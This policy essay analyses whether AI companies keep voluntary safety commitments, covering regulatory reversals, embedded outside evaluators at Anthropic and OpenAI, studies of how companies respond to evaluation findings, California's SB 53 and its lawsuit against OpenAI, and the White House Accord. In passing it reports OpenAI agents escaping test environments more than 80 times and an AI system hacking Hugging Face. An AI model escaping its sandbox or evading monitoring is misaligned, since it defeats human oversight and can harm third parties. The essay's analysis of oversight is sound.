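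The Reserve Bank of Australia's pandemic guidance on interest rates was always conditional on the state of the economy, but many borrowers took it as a promise. According to Banking Day's *RBA admits muddied rates messaging during pandemic*, the bank's own review found that this misunderstanding caused "considerable reputational damage". Anthropic had a similar problem with its pause commitment, which many readers thought was more binding than it was.

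It is less clear how long such damage lasts. *Building Central Bank Credibility* (McMahon and Rholes, 2023) describes an experiment in which a central bank's past accuracy affected how much people relied on its forecasts, though less sharply than theory predicts. People also gave too much weight to the bank's recent record. If companies judge governments the same way, one reversal could undo years of consistency, but a government could also recover its credibility fairly quickly.

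### The reversals in AI policy

A central bank controls the interest rate it talks about, whereas AI companies have had to interpret signals from several governments, and from leaders who often need a legislature or a court to agree before they can act.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February, and the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Both new names left out "safety", but the British institute kept testing models, and in July the White House told the American one to evaluate advanced models for national security risks.

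The federal government also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. Some Republicans in Congress wanted a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies, much like the coal plants in Texas, still faced rules that a court might strike down.

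The EU's AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for many duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. According to the National Law Review, the change took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the deadline, and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. A company that had prepared early had spent money sooner than necessary, which could make it slower to prepare next time. But the delay is weak evidence about frontier safety frameworks, because the EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models are separate and began to apply in August 2025.

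In mid-September 2026, Axios reported that Trump had rejected guardrails on AI, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president. About two weeks later, he and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord.

### Do the dates match?

If companies restrain themselves mainly to avoid rules, they should have done less after each reversal. The table sets the main signals beside what companies did in the months around them:

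| Government signal | Direction | What companies did around that time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: US executive order | Stricter | OpenAI published its first framework in December |
| January 2025: order revoked | Looser | Several companies published their first frameworks in February; Google added a competitor clause in February and OpenAI in April |
| February and June 2025: institutes renamed | Looser | Anthropic activated stronger safeguards in May; xAI published a fuller framework in August |
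| December 2025: order against state laws | Looser | Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February |
| July 2026: EU delay takes effect | Looser | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in August |
| September 2026: guardrails rejected, then the accord | Mixed | OpenAI paused training again and shelved a model; Anthropic delayed training in November |

The early months of 2025 fit the theory fairly well. Publishing a document takes little effort, so many companies published the frameworks they had promised at Seoul even though the threat of federal regulation had faded. A weaker threat should affect how much the frameworks demand, and Google and OpenAI did make theirs easier to relax. But Anthropic had widened its own exception for when rivals act recklessly in October 2024, before Trump was elected and while Biden's order was still in force.

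Anthropic mentioned the political climate when it withdrew its pause commitment, about two and a half months after the December order against state laws. But Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about a year, so the order cannot have started his push for it. Trump's return to office could have influenced him, but so could the company's problems with testing.

The overall threat of regulation may not have fallen in 2025. California passed its law on safety frameworks that September, and European duties began to apply. For illustration, if the chance of binding federal rules fell from 30 to 5 per cent while the chance of binding state rules rose from 40 to 60 per cent, and the two were independent, the chance of facing at least one would have risen from 58 to 62 per cent. A sustained or growing threat of regulation could help explain why the Future of Life Institute saw companies publish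 fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

Competition, rather than mixed signals from regulators, could explain the weaker policies in the table, and incidents could explain most of the pauses. OpenAI's September pause began soon after the president had rejected guardrails. If companies held back only when Washington threatened them, one would not expect a pause at that point.

The two explanations are hard to separate completely. When an AI system breaks into another company, new laws become more likely, so a company that pauses after such an incident may be partly trying to prevent them. Policy reversals can also intensify competition, because a company has more to lose by holding back if it no longer expects a rule to restrain its rivals. AI companies may also have influenced the reversals, since some of them and their leaders lobbied against rules that governments later dropped.

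The accord is compatible with the threat theory. A company that puts the chance of binding rules at 10 per cent should accept only a little voluntary restraint to avoid them, and the accord requires little. But companies might also have signed it to please the president or to reassure the public after the summer's incidents.

The timing is therefore evidence that companies sometimes restrain themselves even when the federal government isn't threatening to regulate them, and that some commitments were weakened for reasons other than a policy reversal. It does not show how strong the frameworks would have been under a steady policy, because all the leading American AI companies faced the same federal reversals at the same time. Dorsey, by contrast, could compare plants in Texas with plants in states whose position was more certain.

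A better test would look at which kinds of precaution companies kept. Coal plants that were unsure about the rule put off building scrubbers but seem to have kept buying cleaner coal. AI companies that are unsure about regulation might likewise keep publishing frameworks and running tests, which they can easily stop, while postponing expensive projects such as protecting model weights from hostile states. Anthropic dropped its requirement for that protection in February 2026, but it may have done so because the protection looked unachievable. Companies' budgets for such projects before and after each reversal would be more informative than the dates on their published policies.

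## What makes a public commitment hold?

Companies seem most likely to keep a safety promise when somebody is already watching them. Precise terms help outsiders recognise a breach, the law can make a breach expensive, and matching promises from rivals reduce the temptation to break the promise. The evidence for these features is uneven, and making promises legally binding can lead companies to promise less.

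Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested when organisations that promised to police themselves did so. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

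The result on threats seems to conflict with the theory that companies restrain themselves to avoid regulation. Short and Toffel argue that enforcement can strengthen or undermine an organisation's own sense that it ought to comply. On this view, managers may treat a promise they volunteered as their own policy, but have reason to do the minimum if they signed to escape a penalty. The result may also reflect selection, because regulators tend to threaten facilities already in trouble, which might have done badly whatever they had promised.

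Outsiders have usually needed an AI company's permission to examine it, so monitoring itself has depended on the company's promise to allow it. A Clean Air Act inspector, by contrast, can visit a factory whether or not its owner has promised anything.

### Precise terms

The public could check which companies had met the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, but nobody could settle whether OpenAI had broken a rule that the company called ambiguous. Much can depend on a single phrase, as with the promise to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company.

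On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators the access of an employee. Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match this, and spoke of "employee-like access". That phrase doesn't specify which files an evaluator could open, because an engineer who trains models and a lawyer who reviews contracts can open very different ones. It also doesn't specify what an evaluator could publish, and most employees aren't allowed to publish anything.

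Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that made the idea more specific by setting five conditions. First, evaluators should be independent, so an AI company should not own them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find. Second, the company should admit several organisations with different expertise. Third, evaluators should be free to publish their methods and findings and to speak to the company's board, and the company should redact only what it must to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security. Fourth, the company should not retaliate against unflattering findings, for instance by suing. Fifth, evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who assess risks, including private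 conversations with staff, except where this would expose the data of customers or other third parties.

These conditions are demanding, and some signatories would benefit from them, including staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which all evaluate AI companies' models.

Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Secrecy and outside review do conflict, because the details of how a company trained a model can be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging its dangers. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day.

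On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The fullest account of OpenAI's terms concerns Apollo, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes it at length. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* adds details about contact with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its own arrangement.

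| Subject | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company computers and office space | Six people for four months |
| Staff contact | Employees may talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk | If an employee who is not on an approved list gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
| Records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records that bear on four agreed claims |
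| Redaction | Anthropic may require it in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it was justified | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | METR may publish on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, which may use what employees said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

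Under the rule on employees' statements, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo must find other evidence or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule reasonably stops rumours from appearing as findings, but it also gives OpenAI a say over information from the people most likely to notice a breach.

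METR works at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but its task at OpenAI is narrower. There it will examine misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and it can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for a further test of OpenAI's monitoring. At Anthropic, METR can report on the company's practices more generally. Because the evaluator is the same, a difference in its abilities can't explain the difference in scope.

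Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that employees help an evaluator find blind spots. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's September wording "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly. Korbak may have a grievance over his dismissal, but he had also been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

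OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing.

This is a fair defence of the programme's usefulness. Apollo does not need every Slack message to test whether training rewarded a model for evading its safeguards. But an evaluator working from a list of agreed questions is less likely to discover a problem nobody thought to ask about. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. An evaluator who could talk freely to those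 researchers might have learned about the gap before the attack.

The AI Evaluator Forum published its conditions two months before OpenAI's announcement, and METR made its proposal one month before. Standards were therefore not entirely missing, although neither of these binds any company.

Neither company fully meets the Forum's conditions. Anthropic comes much closer than OpenAI on access and publication, but it withholds model architecture, and the letter makes an exception only for the data of customers and other third parties. OpenAI does better on variety, with four organisations working on different subjects. Only METR has reached the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, which reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

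Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, which weakens the evaluators' independence. An organisation that hopes to be invited back has reason to soften its criticism, even if its contract protects it. Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire declined, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Protection from retaliation is harder to judge at either company, because it won't be tested until an evaluator publishes something damaging.

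Anthropic has therefore kept most of its promise, while OpenAI has done something useful that falls short of what Altman said. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the programme meets those commitments, but not that it meets Altman's pledge. The four contracts can therefore count as compliance or as a breach, depending on which promise a reader checks them against.

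The pledges probably changed the companies' conduct less than the new arrangements suggest. Anthropic says it had been building its three-tier system since the previous year, and METR had already reviewed several of its risk reports. OpenAI had worked with outside evaluators for years. The clearest change is in the right to publish. Anthropic sought significant control over publication, then gave up its veto after its chief executive had made a prominent promise and while evaluators and journalists were pressing for details.

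### Outside verification

A company may do nothing about a danger that an evaluator finds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of how companies had responded to evaluations. It collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

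Most of these findings did not call for a response. The study identified 211 that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, the study found no specific and proportionate response, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, that the company had publicly linked to the finding.

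Companies may have dealt with some of the 154 quietly, or without crediting the outsider who found the problem. If they had silently dealt with half of the 154, the true response rate would be about 57 per cent instead of 14. The study can't distinguish quiet fixes from inaction, for much the same reason that Wang and colleagues couldn't distinguish poor security from secrecy. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the study, had already publicly supported stronger evaluation by signing the Forum's letter.

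Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who relies on outside testing to enforce a company's promises. A framework that requires a company to act on serious risks is hard to trust if nobody can see whether the company acted on the ones outsiders reported. Governments did not make up for this, as the study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings and took binding action in only one of those cases.

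Reviewers can have more influence when a company asks them to examine a particular document. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the risk that its models might automate AI research and development. METR published both its original review and an updated one, so readers can see what changed, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report as the updated review anticipated. But improving a report does not by itself make a model safer, and the Belfer study looked for changes to models and safeguards.

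Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose its examiner, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish. An outside check may achieve little if nobody has to respond to it. This may explain why, in the study by Li and colleagues, adding outside certification to a voluntary safety programme had no detectable effect on accidents.

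The Belfer study compares evaluators of AI with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends borrowing some of their formal procedures. Under such procedures, an AI company might have to answer each serious finding by a deadline, say what it will change, and let the evaluator test again. The company could still reject a finding, but it would have to do so openly.

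### Legal consequences

The law can make a voluntary promise enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against deceptive business practices, including claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2011, the FTC charged Facebook with breaking promises about its users' privacy. Facebook paid no fine but settled by accepting an order that governed its future conduct. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had violated that order.

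Deception law applies more easily to AI companies' claims about what they do now than to their promises about the future. The claim "We test every model before release" becomes false once the company skips a test. But if a company sincerely promises, "We will halt development at this danger level," and later openly withdraws the promise, it may not have deceived anyone. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which would be hard for a pledge about the share of computing power that goes to safety research.

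California's SB 53 avoids some of these difficulties. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first American law to regulate frontier developers. The largest developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, so a breach can be illegal even if no customer was misled. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risks. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which should make it riskier to make the kind of silent revisions Zhu found.

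New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53.

These fines are small for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. If launching a model a month early is worth $50 million, a $1 million fine would not deter a company even if it was certain to be caught. But the laws also give officials a reason to investigate, and if Short and Toffel's findings apply to AI companies, closer surveillance could do more than the fines to make them keep their promises. Jenner & Block reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative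 technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its four assessors, Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by making misleading public statements about the safety of its development and testing. The second is that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large.

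The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI had assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, but Bonta says it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment.

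According to these reports, the suit is mainly about whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading and its testing was dangerous. The reports do not describe it as an attempt to enforce the White House or Seoul commitments, and neither claim is brought directly under SB 53. The nuisance claim could succeed even if OpenAI had never promised anything. The case could therefore establish that a company must not misdescribe its safety practices, but leave open whether it must keep a promise about its future conduct.

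The state asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total penalty depends heavily on what a court counts as a violation. OpenAI reported more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it instead counted every customer who received a misleading statement, a million customers would bring that to $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and the court to order changes in how the company operates.

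The investigation has already produced information that voluntary disclosure had not. NPR reports that OpenAI gave the attorney general's office the figure of more than 80 cases, which is higher than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The company reported these cases itself, and most may not have been attacks on anyone.

OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the claims. If California wins mainly because OpenAI described its precautions too favourably, other companies could respond by improving their precautions or by saying less about them.

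### When legal force leads to smaller promises

Nike has previously responded to the same Californian law by saying less. In 2002, the state's Supreme Court ruled that Nike's statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, which consumers could challenge as misleading. Nike then decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report for that year. It settled the case in 2003 and published its next report in 2005. The threat of liability may have made Nike's statements more careful, but it also left the public with less information for several years.

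SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but they can still promise less in it. A company that voluntarily promises ten precautions and takes six might, once breaches become illegal, promise five and take all five. Its compliance would rise from 60 to 100 per cent, but it would take one fewer precaution. Downs and colleagues gave a similar warning about treaties.

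In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a separate, voluntary policy. Anthropic can therefore set more ambitious aims in the RSP without making each one a legal duty, which may be why it is still willing to publish them.

The arrangement also legally binds a company to the document it has most reason to write cautiously. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment from the voluntary policy two months later, and the law did not stop it. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk offers some protection, because it can also apply to the RSP.

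Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to promise little by deciding what a framework must require, but a stricter law would be harder to pass. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. SB 53, which had lighter demands, passed a year later. According to SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way*, critics say SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure instead of security requirements. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while Meta and OpenAI initially lobbied against it.

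### Reciprocity among rivals

A promise is easier to keep if rivals are making the same sacrifice. Short and Toffel's results are consistent with this, since facilities kept their promises more often when regulators watched their competitors closely too. One likely reason is that a company then worries less about losing business to a competitor that cuts corners.

Rivals can also copy a promise quickly. Altman matched Amodei's pledge within a day, and the Forum's letter links to statements by Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft about embedding evaluators. Matching the substance of the pledge took longer, and OpenAI's version was smaller. A company can admit evaluators without giving up customers, so rivals should find it easier to match each other on this than on a pause in training.

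For a more expensive safeguard, reciprocity works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing. A hypothetical company gains 15 a year by secretly dropping a safeguard that all its rivals maintain. When they find out, they drop it too, and the company loses 10 a year for five years in the resulting race. Cheating leaves it worse off if its rivals find out after one year, because it gains 15 and loses 50, but better off if they take four years, because it gains 60 and still loses only 50. Evaluators who work inside several companies could shorten that delay if their contracts let them report what they find.

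The White House Accord is the broadest attempt so far to put the leading American companies under the same terms. Its six signatories agreed to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. The accord is still not legally binding, but it has had deadlines since 3 December 2026. Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by 31 December, and minimum standards and a board review by 31 January 2027.

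The deadlines make the accord more precise, and because all signatories share them, none has to go first. The deadlines also make some failures easy to notice, such as a company having no auditor on 31 December. But the Seoul deadline was just as clear, and some signatories missed it or met it with thresholds too vague to test. An audit can be equally weak if the company chooses a friendly auditor, limits the records the auditor sees or ignores the report.

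The accord also leaves out developers in China and Europe, so a signatory can argue that its most important rivals are not bound. This matters less for a commitment to hire an auditor than it would for a commitment to delay a model. If the minimum standards due in January require a company to hold back a product, signatories will have a much stronger reason to consider what their rivals are doing.
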